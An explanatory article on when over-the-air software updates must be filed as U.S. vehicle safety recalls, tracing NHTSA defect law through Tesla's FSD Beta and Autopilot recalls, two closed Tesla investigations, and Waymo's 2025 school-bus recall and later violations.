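# Over-the-air software updates as vehicle safety recalls in the United States

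## When a software update must be filed as a safety recall

A vehicle safety recall in the United States is a legal process in which the manufacturer reports a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, then notifies owners and fixes the defect free of charge. A faulty air bag has to be fixed at a dealer, but not every recall requires a visit. Manufacturers can often fix software defects with an over-the-air (OTA) update, which is new software sent to the vehicle wirelessly. Tesla carried out its 2023 recalls of Full Self-Driving Beta and Autopilot this way.

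Carmakers also send out many updates that are not recalls, and the two can look identical to a driver. Defect law determines which updates a manufacturer must file as recalls, and it is unusually important for driving software.

No federal official has to approve a car before it goes on sale. Instead, under the U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020), the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment* bars the sale of a new vehicle that fails an applicable standard or lacks that certificate. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, seat belts and windshield wipers, and have very little to do with how software drives. In June 2026, for example, NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a brake pedal or hand brake in vehicles that no human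 will ever drive. The law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) explains that such vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance, but that NHTSA treats whether the software brakes at the right moment in traffic as "an independent question".

Level 2 driver-assistance software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it at all times. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a driverless robotaxi, does all the driving under set conditions.

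By the middle of 2026, neither Level 2 systems nor automated driving systems (ADS) had their own federal performance rules. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot write regulations, recommended in March that NHTSA regulate Level 2 systems, and Covington found that NHTSA had yet to respond. In June NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary program for automated vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would direct the agency to write ADS rules. Until a measure like that passes, the main federal tool for dealing with a car that drives badly is the safety recall, which is also used for defective parts.

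### The duty to file

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, usually called the Safety Act, requires a manufacturer to file a recall when a vehicle has a safety-related defect, meaning one that poses an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety. The existence of a defect and the unreasonableness of its risk are separate tests, so a vehicle can have a defect that doesn't require a recall. Courts developed both tests in the 1970s, largely in cases the government brought against General Motors, and NHTSA (2016) summarized them in an enforcement bulletin on automated safety technologies.

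The leading case on what counts as a defect is a 1975 decision about wheels. A part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes neglect and abuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee. "Significant" means only more than a trivial number, judged against how often comparable parts fail, how much the part matters to safe driving and how severe the harm is. The government can rely on a record of failures without explaining why the part fails. If the cause is known, the government doesn't need that record, and NHTSA gives software as an example of something that can be defective before it has ever failed.

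The risk test is whether the defect is likely to be associated with more than a negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. The worse the hazard, the smaller that number can be. In a 1977 case about carburetors that caused engine fires, the court considered even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries unreasonably large. For a hazard of that sort, it doesn't matter that nobody has been hurt yet or that failures are declining. Some failures, such as a fire or a loss of control, can count as safety-related however few crashes they are likely to cause.

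Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety. Part 573 of the federal vehicle regulations, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), gives it five working days to do so. Manufacturers have long found this deadline tight. A letter in *FMVSR Interpretation* (Carter, 1971) records a request from International Harvester, a truck maker, for 15 days instead.

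The filing deadline runs from the manufacturer's own decision that a defect exists, but NHTSA does not accept that a company can avoid filing by never deciding. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2021) counted the five days from the point at which the manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect, and cited a 1987 court decision in support.

To file a recall, the manufacturer submits a defect report, which is public. The first version can contain little more than the manufacturer's name, the vehicles involved, and a description of the defect and its risk. The manufacturer can add the remaining items as it confirms them. Those an outsider would most want to read are among these later items, which include an estimate of the share of recalled vehicles that have the defect, the plan for the remedy, and a chronology of the main events behind the decision, with a dated summary of warranty claims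 and field reports.

Part 577, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2022), requires the manufacturer to send owners a letter by first-class mail within 60 days of filing the defect report, and prescribes much of the wording. The letter must have "IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL" at the top in capitals. It must state that the manufacturer has decided that a safety defect exists, and may not imply that there is no defect or that the defect is unrelated to safety.

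In an OTA recall, the paper letter may arrive weeks after the car has installed the fix. A 2015 law, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Notification procedures*, gave NHTSA 270 days to add electronic notice to the rules. More than ten years later, NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) still described electronic notice as a proposal.

The remedy must be free, unless the first buyer bought the vehicle more than 15 years before the recall. Under section 30120 of the U.S. Code, the manufacturer may choose to repair the vehicle, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation. If it chooses repair but doesn't fix the vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, it owes the owner a replacement or a refund. The duty applies when the vehicle is "presented for remedy", a phrase clearly written for repairs at a service counter. After filing, the manufacturer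 sends NHTSA progress reports for eight quarters and then once a year for three years. A manufacturer that considers its defect inconsequential to safety can apply for an exemption, which NHTSA may grant only after public notice and a chance for comment.

A recall and an ordinary update may contain identical code and differ only in the filing and the legal duties that come with it. Without a filing, there is no public description of the defect or dated history of what the manufacturer knew. Owners get no letter, and the manufacturer has no statutory duty to replace the car or refund the price if the fix is inadequate.

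### Voluntary recalls and the investigations behind them

Companies and news reports often call a recall "voluntary", meaning that the manufacturer itself decided that its vehicles have a safety-related defect. Once it has decided that, it must file. NHTSA can also order a recall. The agency publishes an initial decision that a defect exists, gives the manufacturer and other interested parties a chance to respond, and then makes a final decision and orders the recall. The manufacturer can contest the order in court. Cases rarely get that far, because manufacturers usually file a "voluntary" recall first, sometimes after years of pressure.

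Pressure to file a recall comes from NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI). Its staff read complaints from owners and reports from manufacturers, and when they see a pattern they can open a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. ODI then sends the manufacturer information requests. In 2021, a company that failed to answer one fully and on time risked a penalty of up to $22,992 per violation per day, capped at about $115 million for a related series of violations. ODI may close the case after the preliminary evaluation or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, a deeper study of the suspected defect that can end in a recall or in closure. ODI can also open a recall query, a separate type of investigation, to examine whether an earlier recall was adequate.

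### How software came under the law

The Safety Act covers vehicles and "motor vehicle equipment". NHTSA considers software to be equipment, including programs, code, data and updates that arrive after the sale. It stated this position after some commenters on a draft of its 2016 bulletin questioned whether software was equipment.

An update can itself be a defect if it introduces an unreasonable risk into a previously safe car. A missing update can also be a defect if the manufacturer's failure to supply it leaves the car unsafe. In its guidance bulletin, NHTSA also held manufacturers responsible for foreseeable lapses by drivers. It gave the example of a partly automated system that lets the driver give up control but doesn't adequately provide for a distracted driver who suddenly has to take it back. This example, written seven years before the Autopilot recall, fairly describes the central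 worry about Level 2 systems. The bulletin is nonbinding guidance, but the court decisions it cites are law.

The bulletin had no explicit rule for a manufacturer that finds a risk, quietly removes it with an OTA update, and considers the matter finished. The question came up in September 2021. ODI had opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot (PE21-020) the month before, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In late September, Tesla sent some of its cars an update that helped Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in low light, alert the driver and adjust the car's speed, but it did not file a recall.

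On 12 October NHTSA wrote to Tesla that a manufacturer that issues an OTA update to mitigate a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk must also file a recall notice on time. It also sent questions for Tesla to answer by 1 November. NHTSA wanted a chronology of the events and studies that led to the update, including any releases in "shadow mode", where software runs in the background without controlling the car. It asked which incidents in the field had prompted the update, and whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash already under investigation. It also asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall and, if not, on what technical or legal basis.

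NHTSA's rule requires a recall only if there is an unreasonable risk, and the agency's letter contains no finding that there was one. Morris (2021), in *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall*, nevertheless reported that, in NHTSA's view, the update should have triggered a recall.

The dispute is over whether the old software had a safety defect. A manufacturer can argue that it did not, that a driver using a Level 2 system is supposed to watch the road and can see a fire engine, and that the update merely improved a good product. If every safety improvement counted as an admission of a defect, companies would have a reason to hold improvements back. But if a company could relabel any repair as an improvement, it would have almost no duty to file recalls for problems it can fix wirelessly. If the new software would have prevented the earlier crashes, it is much harder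 to maintain that the old software posed no unreasonable risk.

No public ruling settled whether the emergency-light update that prompted the 2021 rule required a recall, and Tesla did not file one for it. NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in 2022, and the investigation led to the Autopilot recall of December 2023, which concerned how the system keeps drivers attentive. The 2021 rule remains the agency's stated position.

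### Two investigations that ended without a recall

Two cases that ODI closed in 2026 give a better idea of which software updates must be filed as recalls in practice. In both, Tesla had changed the software without filing a recall for the change.

The smaller investigation concerned Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner call the car across a parking lot from a phone. Tesla classes it as a Level 2 system, with the person holding the phone supervising. ODI opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24033, on 6 January 2025, covering an estimated 2,585,000 cars. The closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 159 incidents, including 97 crashes. Nobody was hurt. The cars mostly bumped into parking gates, neighboring parked cars and short bollards, typically early in a session. The app did not give users a full view around the car.

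Tesla sent out six updates while the investigation was open. Four of them, all in January 2025, dealt with blocked cameras, after two cars with snow over their front cameras had driven into parked vehicles. Another, in February, improved the response to moving gates, and one in November added object detections from a separate neural network. ODI closed the case on 3 April 2026, saying that incidents were rare and minor. The closure doesn't prove that the updates worked, because the summary doesn't compare incident rates before and after them.

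ODI also counted the snow crashes, although the owners could see the obstructed camera image in the app and failed to stop the car. Under the 2016 bulletin, foreseeable user error of this kind doesn't excuse the design.

The larger case concerned phantom braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. From late 2021, owners complained that their cars braked for no reason on the highway while adaptive cruise control or Autopilot was on. ODI had 99 complaints by the end of that year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened a preliminary evaluation, PE22002, covering 695,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It kept the case open for more than four years without moving it past that stage. By the end, the count was about 25,900 incidents with duplicates removed, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026).

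None of the complaints described a crash. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop. Some of the behavior in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone.

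Tesla released two firmware updates aimed at the problem, in February and March 2022. Complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The firmware may have caused this decline, but NHTSA observed that complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity, including news coverage and the opening of the investigation itself. The summary also gives no yearly figures for 2022 or 2023, when a sharp effect of the firmware ought to have been visible. ODI closed the case on 29 June 2026 because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". Although Tesla had sent software in both cases, this one is officially recorded as closed "without a manufacturer action" and the Summon case as closed "with manufacturer Over-the-Air (OTA) updates".

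Per car on the road, phantom braking produced roughly 600 times as many reported incidents as Summon. Its 25,900 incidents almost certainly meet the low threshold for a "significant number of failures", so it would have been recalled if frequency alone were decisive. The outcome seems to have depended on the other test, whether the risk was unreasonable. Sudden slowdowns in fast traffic might be expected to cause rear-end collisions, but ODI had not identified any after four years of reports. Collisions did occur with Summon, but at walking pace and in a tiny fraction of sessions.

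Whether an update must be filed as a recall depends on how dangerous the old software was. It doesn't depend on the size of the change, how the change reaches the car, or even whether the manufacturer made it to improve safety. This test is sensible but hard for outsiders to apply, because the manufacturer makes the judgment first, in private and with the best data, and NHTSA may need years to check it.

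NHTSA stated in both closing summaries that closing the investigation is not a finding that no safety-related defect exists, and that it may act again if circumstances warrant. One serious injury to a pedestrian might be enough for the agency to act again on Summon.

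## Tesla's 2023 recalls of Full Self-Driving Beta and Autopilot

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars over a feature of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta software called "rolling stop", which let them pass through all-way-stop intersections at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) fully explained the cause. The feature was designed to do this when seven conditions held, including that the owner had switched it on and the car detected no pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars nearby. Tesla disabled the feature with an over-the-air update, and owners could check the change at the next stop sign. The two large recalls of 2023 dealt with vaguer problems, which Tesla explained less fully.

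### Full Self-Driving Beta (23V-085)

FSD Beta is a Level 2 system that steers on city streets, so it must handle traffic lights, stop signs and turn lanes. In early 2023 it cost $15,000, and as many as 400,000 owners were trying it out on public roads (Krisher, 2023, *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*).

On 25 January 2023, NHTSA told Tesla that it had concerns about how Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta handled four kinds of road situation and asked for a recall. After several meetings, Tesla agreed on 7 February to a recall, and on 15 February it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). The recall covers 362,758 vehicles that had FSD Beta or were about to get it. Tesla estimated that 100% of them had the defect, but this percentage is much less informative for software than for a bad batch of air bags, because every car runs a copy of the same program.

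NHTSA described the same four behaviors more bluntly the next day in its acknowledgement letter, *Full Self-Driving Software May Cause Crash* (2023). Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*, in the agency's recall file, gives the fullest account of the fix.

| Situation | Defect according to Tesla | Defect according to NHTSA | Fix according to Tesla |
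|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow lights | Driving through some intersections on a "stale" yellow | Entering on a steady yellow "without due caution" | The software weighs the braking needed to stop, the time needed to cross, and how far the car will get before the light turns red |
| Stop signs | "The perceived duration of the vehicle's static position" | Entering without a complete stop | The slowdown before the sign should feel "more perceptible and natural" |
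| Speed limits | Adjusting speed in some zones, given the signs and the driver's own setting | Responding too little to new limits, or to a driver's setting above the limit | The car reacts earlier to signs, and the display glows if the set speed is more than 50% over the limit |
| Turn-only lanes | Changing lanes out of a turn-only lane to go straight | Going straight through from a turn-only lane | The car treats this as a lane change and signals |

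Tesla said FSD Beta could, in rare circumstances, "potentially infringe upon local traffic laws or customs" before some drivers intervened. NHTSA wrote that the system might let the car "act unsafe around intersections".

The fixes are modest. Tesla did not promise a complete stop at stop signs, although it had recalled the same software a year earlier to make it stop. A car in a turn-only lane may still go straight, but it will signal first. On a road with a 40 mph limit, the speed warning appears only when the driver has set a speed above 60 mph. Tesla also stopped letting drivers set a fixed number of mph over the limit and kept only the percentage option, presumably because 10 mph over the limit matters more in a 20 mph zone than on a highway.

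None of these details are in the defect report. Tesla described the remedy there in one sentence, promising an update that would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers". It answered the form's question about how the new software differs from the old by saying that only the new software has the improvements. It marked the cause of the defect "NR", for "not reported". NHTSA apparently found the report incomplete, because its letter listed a description of the remedy program as an unmet requirement and called for an amended report.

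The report contains little evidence of harm. Tesla knew of no injuries or deaths and had found 18 warranty claims that might be related. The earliest dates from May 2019, more than a year before the first owners received FSD Beta, so it is very unlikely to concern that software. An unreasonable safety risk is enough for a recall even if nobody has been hurt, and NHTSA relied on its own tests to establish one. According to Krisher, the agency said the tests had revealed such a risk because the software did not follow traffic laws closely enough.

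While it worked on the fix, Tesla stopped giving FSD Beta to customers who had signed up but not yet received it, according to Hetzner's *Tesla halts rollout of self-driving tech ahead of Investor Day* (2023). Owners who already had the software kept it. In an interim letter, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla told owners that a safety defect existed, that the remedy was not yet available and that they did not need to do anything. In the final letter, Tesla asked them to check that the car had software version 2022.45.10 or later.

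That release contained FSD Beta 11.3.1, which Tesla began sending out on 6 March, 40 days after NHTSA's request. Cars with an older Nvidia Tegra processor had to wait longer, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*.

Version 11.3.1 was also a major upgrade. The release notes in Tesla North's *Tesla Launches FSD Beta 11.3.1 for Regular Testers [Release Notes]* (2023) list fourteen changes besides the four recall items. The biggest replaced Tesla's highway driving software, which was more than four years old. Others affected how the car turned, changed lanes in dense traffic and passed parked cars. Tesla gave figures for some of the changes, such as a 5% improvement in detecting motorbikes, but none for the four recall items. Anyone who noticed the cars driving better or worse that spring would have had trouble telling whether the recall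 fix was responsible.

Raj Rajkumar, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that he doubted an update could fix all of the problems, because Tesla would have fixed them long before if it could. He also asked whether NHTSA would require testing before the release. The agency answered that it works closely with automakers on remedies "to ensure adequacy", but did not say that it would require testing. NHTSA later opened an investigation of every version of FSD, including how it handles traffic lights and stop signs.

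### Autopilot (23V-838)

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which maintains the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot on 13 August 2021, after eleven crashes at scenes where first responders were at work. The crashes injured seventeen people and killed one, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021).

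Tesla filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* on 12 December 2023. The recall covers 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every Tesla sold in the United States since the company activated Autopilot in 2015 (Krisher, *Tesla is having to fix 2m cars over a defective system*, 2023).

Most of Tesla's description of the defect covers how Autosteer works and what the driver must do. The last sentence states the defect, which is that in some circumstances Autosteer's controls may not be prominent or extensive enough "to prevent driver misuse". These controls are the alerts and checks meant to keep the driver attentive. Tesla did not report any fault in how Autopilot steers or brakes.

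The promised remedy was a set of additional alerts and checks, which would vary with the car's hardware. A later letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), explains what they were in practice:

- Tesla made the text of the attention warnings larger and moved it higher on the center screen, but only in the Model 3 and Model Y.
- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting on, a driver who overrides the steering also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably. Otherwise the cruise control stays on, and a driver may not realize that the car has stopped steering. Tesla left the setting off by default in cars already on the road.
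- The car monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- Away from highways, it demanded more attention as the car approached traffic controls.
- A driver who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. This took three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car could use a cabin camera.

Tesla quickly delivered the first version of the fix. According to the defect report, the company decided on 5 December to issue the recall, after seven weeks of meetings in which it had proposed software remedies to NHTSA. By midday on 7 December, new cars were getting the fix at the factory. The first owners were due to receive it, as version 2023.44.30, around the day Tesla filed the report.

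Owners of cars with a cabin camera and recent Autopilot hardware received the update first. The rest had to wait, as Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* explained to customers, and nobody had to visit a service center. On 20 December, some older Model S and Model X cars still had no remedy, according to Tesla's service bulletin *Update Vehicle Software to Incorporate Additional Autosteer Controls* (2023).

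Tesla again marked the cause "not reported" and listed nine warranty claims that might be related. Warranty claims are a poor way to look for this defect, because a driver who stops watching the road has nothing for a dealer to repair. The report mentions the eleven crashes that started the investigation but gives no count of deaths or injuries.

### The crashes behind the Autopilot recall

NHTSA published the main evidence in April 2024, more than four months after the recall, when it closed the engineering analysis (EA22002). *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes NHTSA's review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

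NHTSA examined 446 of the crashes in detail, using video, data logs and the cars' event recorders. The other 510 came from reports that Tesla had to file under NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order on crashes involving driving automation. The agency relied mainly on Tesla's own narratives for these, and had video and logs for only some.

| How NHTSA sorted the crashes | Detailed review, 2018 to August 2022 | Supplemental review, August 2022 to August 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
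|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta in use | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
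| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| All crashes | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

The agency based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three groups and set aside the other 489, which included more than half of the fatal crashes.

The 211 frontal crashes, which killed 14 people, are central to the case. In 109 of them, NHTSA could measure how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. This was five seconds or more in 59 crashes, and over ten seconds in 19 of those. At 70 mph, a car travels about 500 feet in five seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents where the agency could trace the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

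These drivers appear not to have ignored Autopilot's warnings. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation in 2022, it reviewed 16 crashes into first-responder and road-maintenance vehicles and had detailed data for eleven (*Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, 2022). All eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel, and none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine had received no attention warning until the last minute before impact, and four of those had received none at all during that stretch of Autopilot use. Autopilot mainly checked for hands on the wheel, so the drivers had met its requirement without watching the road.

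This is what makes the defect one of design, since foreseeable misuse by drivers doesn't excuse a system that invites it.

The same explanation fits the accidental shutdowns. In these crashes, the driver turned the wheel enough to cancel Autosteer, the cruise control stayed on, and the car drifted out of its lane. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds later. The explanation fits the slippery-road crashes less well, because the tires lost their grip, but the agency counted them as further evidence that drivers could use Autopilot in conditions Tesla advised against.

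The analysis does not establish how often cars crash with Autopilot on. Tesla learns of crashes through data the car transmits, which requires a cellular connection and an antenna that survives the impact. It mostly receives crash data only when an air bag or a similar explosive-triggered device has gone off. Air bags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record, according to NHTSA, which also found Autopilot crashes missing from Tesla's data. Tesla's published safety figures typically count miles driven per deployment of an air bag or similar device, so they leave out most ordinary collisions.

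There is also no comparison group of drivers without Autopilot. Inattentive drivers hit visible objects in all kinds of cars, and the 211 frontal crashes don't show whether they do so more often in a Tesla on Autopilot. But NHTSA didn't need a crash rate to find a defect, and 14 deaths in crashes of one type are strong evidence of an unreasonable risk.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with Level 2 systems from other manufacturers. Raw crash counts could make Autopilot look worse by comparison, because most of the other companies rely on customers to report crashes and so may hear of fewer. The agency said that this did not fully explain the difference in reports, and that it had also considered how the crashes happened and how the systems worked.

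In the other systems the agency tested, lane-centering paused when the driver nudged the steering and then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the driver's hand and then switched Autosteer off, which discourages drivers from helping to steer. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas rivals use words like "assist". It called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that is easy to turn on and can do a lot. The published analysis doesn't name the other companies or give their individual results, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

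NHTSA concluded in its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), that this mismatch had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

### The two reports compared

The FSD Beta recall changed how the software drives, while the Autopilot recall changed how it supervises the driver. This difference helps explain why Tesla filed the first recall three weeks after NHTSA requested it, while the second followed more than two years of investigation. Engineers can test whether a car stops at a stop sign by driving it up to one. Testing whether a warning keeps drivers attentive is harder because the result depends on the drivers, including those who have grown bored with the system after months of use. For Autopilot, NHTSA had to reconstruct hundreds of crashes.

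Tesla left the cause blank for both recalls, though it could probably have said something about each. Engineers often cannot say why a neural network like the one in FSD Beta behaves as it does, but Tesla's fix for yellow lights was to change how the software weighs stopping against going, so it presumably had some idea of what was wrong with the old method. Tesla had even less reason to omit the cause for Autopilot, because its engineers chose when the warnings would appear, how large they would be and what drivers had to do to satisfy them. The company could have described those choices as precisely as it had described the seven conditions for a rolling stop.

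In both reports, Tesla said it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis. It said it was recalling FSD Beta "out of an abundance of caution" and Autopilot "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. A company that expects lawsuits over crashes has an obvious reason to avoid conceding a defect. Yet in the FSD Beta letters, whose wording the rules largely dictate, Tesla told owners it had decided that a safety defect existed. When NHTSA closed the Autopilot case, it wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion".

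Neither report contains any test results for the remedy, and the form has no field for them. The filings therefore don't show whether the new software ran any stop signs in testing, or whether the new alerts made drivers look up sooner. In May 2024, just after opening a recall query into the Autopilot remedy, NHTSA asked Tesla for the tests behind it. Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), and there is no public version.

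## How regulators find out whether the update fixed the problem

After a recall, the manufacturer sends NHTSA progress reports showing how many vehicles have received the remedy. The completion rate is the share of all recalled vehicles that have received it. This rate is a constant worry in recalls that require a visit to a garage, because some owners move, sell the car or ignore the letter, and the faulty part stays in the car until somebody brings it in.

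Remote recalls largely avoid this problem. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because it could drive past stopped school buses. All of them had received the new software 23 days before Waymo filed the recall, so the completion rate was 100% from the first day.

In an air bag recall, installing the new part is nearly the same as fixing the problem, because engineers can test the part in a laboratory and it should work the same way in a customer's car. Driving software has to handle situations that nobody listed in advance, so a fix that works in one may fail in another. A software recall can therefore reach a completion rate of 100% and leave every recalled vehicle with a fix that doesn't work. Eleven months after the school-bus recall, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Waymo's fix had worked.

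To judge a fix, the agency needs evidence of how the updated cars behave. It can get this from crash reports, its own test drives, data it demands from the company, and footage recorded by outsiders. Its formal procedure for judging whether a recall fix worked is called a recall query.

### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

NHTSA opened a recall query into the Autopilot remedy, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024, four and a half months after Tesla filed the recall. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the NHTSA document that opened the query, lists 20 crashes and no injuries. The crashes were of the same three kinds that the agency had based its original case on.

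The 20 crashes occurred over four and a half months, a rate of fewer than five a month. In the last year of its earlier review, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these kinds, or about 18 a month. The drop is hard to interpret because Tesla sent the update out in stages, crash reports take time to arrive, and the agency gave no figure for how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. The crashes do show that the remedy had not eliminated the problem, though larger warnings and extra checks were unlikely to do so.

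NHTSA had also tested some updated cars itself and found the preliminary results concerning. These tests are potentially better evidence than the crash count, because a tester can deliberately look away from the road and time how long the car takes to give a warning. But the opening document doesn't describe the tests or give any results.

The agency was also concerned that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. This description fits the single-pull setting for starting Autopilot. A car with the right software version counts toward the completion rate even if its owner never finds that setting.

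Tesla had also sent out updates outside the recall for issues that seemed related to NHTSA's original concerns. The agency wanted to know why Tesla had not included them in the recall or determined that they fixed a safety defect. A similar dispute arose in 2021 over the emergency-light update. The additional updates also make it harder to attribute any fall in crashes to the official remedy.

Full Self-Driving (FSD) software has changed so much that the question of whether the 2023 recall update fixed the problem is nearly out of date. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, into FSD cars running red lights and driving in the wrong lane. The investigation partly overlaps with the 2023 recall, which covered four behaviors, including how cars handled stale yellow lights and going straight from turn-only lanes. A car that misjudges a yellow light may well enter the intersection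 on red. But the recall did not cover running red lights, and it covered only one kind of lane error.

NHTSA opened PE25012 as a new defect investigation rather than a recall query, which makes sense because Tesla had replaced the 2023 remedy with later versions of FSD. If a car runs a red light in 2025, the old fix may have been inadequate, a later update may have undone it, or the fault may not have existed in 2023. The cause matters a great deal for judging whether the recall worked, even though it makes little difference to public safety.

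### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's school-bus recall is easier to follow because Waymo owns all the cars, knows which software each one was running, and explained what went wrong. It left the form's box for the cause blank, as Tesla had, but gave the cause in its description of the defect (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

Waymo's software already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

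This was a regression, a fault that an update introduces into behavior that was acceptable before. The feature for making way had not caused the problem until the predictions changed. Testing the new predictions alone would probably have missed the fault, because it came from how the two parts worked together.

On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes what sounds like a considerably more serious incident in Atlanta on the same day, though the two may be the same. In that account, the car came out of a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students who were getting off.

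NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media and opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. The agency knew of only one incident but thought others had very likely occurred, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The next steps came quickly:

- **October:** Waymo's engineers, looking into a rise in such incidents, found the cause and wrote a fix.
- **30 October:** The company's Field Safety Committee decided to release the fix without waiting for the next regular update. It also began to study how dangerous the behavior was.
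- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo updated all the affected cars.
- **2 December:** Its Safety Board decided on a recall, after reviewing data that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.
- **3 December:** NHTSA sent Waymo a formal request for information (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).
- **10 December:** Waymo filed the recall.

Waymo therefore filed almost six weeks after deciding that the fix could not wait. That looks late by NHTSA's "knew or should have known" test, though Waymo could argue that in October it had not yet established that the risk was unreasonable. The delay postponed the public explanation, but it did not leave cars on the road with the old software, as it would have in a recall that required garage repairs.

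Waymo reported 12 traffic citations connected to illegal school bus passing between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. When it announced the recall on 5 December, it said its recent fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service, despite a request from authorities in Texas, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### Violations after the fix

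The request came from the Austin school district, whose complaints provided the first outside check on the fix. Waymo had told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. According to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, the district replied on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since then. These violations are weak evidence against the fix because the rollout ran from 5 to 17 November, so some of the cars may still have been running the old software.

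By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in total, the latest on 12 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The January violations are harder to explain away because every affected car had been running the new software for eight weeks by then.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating the Austin incidents. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), its preliminary account of the one on 12 January, describes a Waymo car with no passengers that approached the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent a query to Waymo's remote assistance staff about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the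 stop arms were still out and students were boarding.

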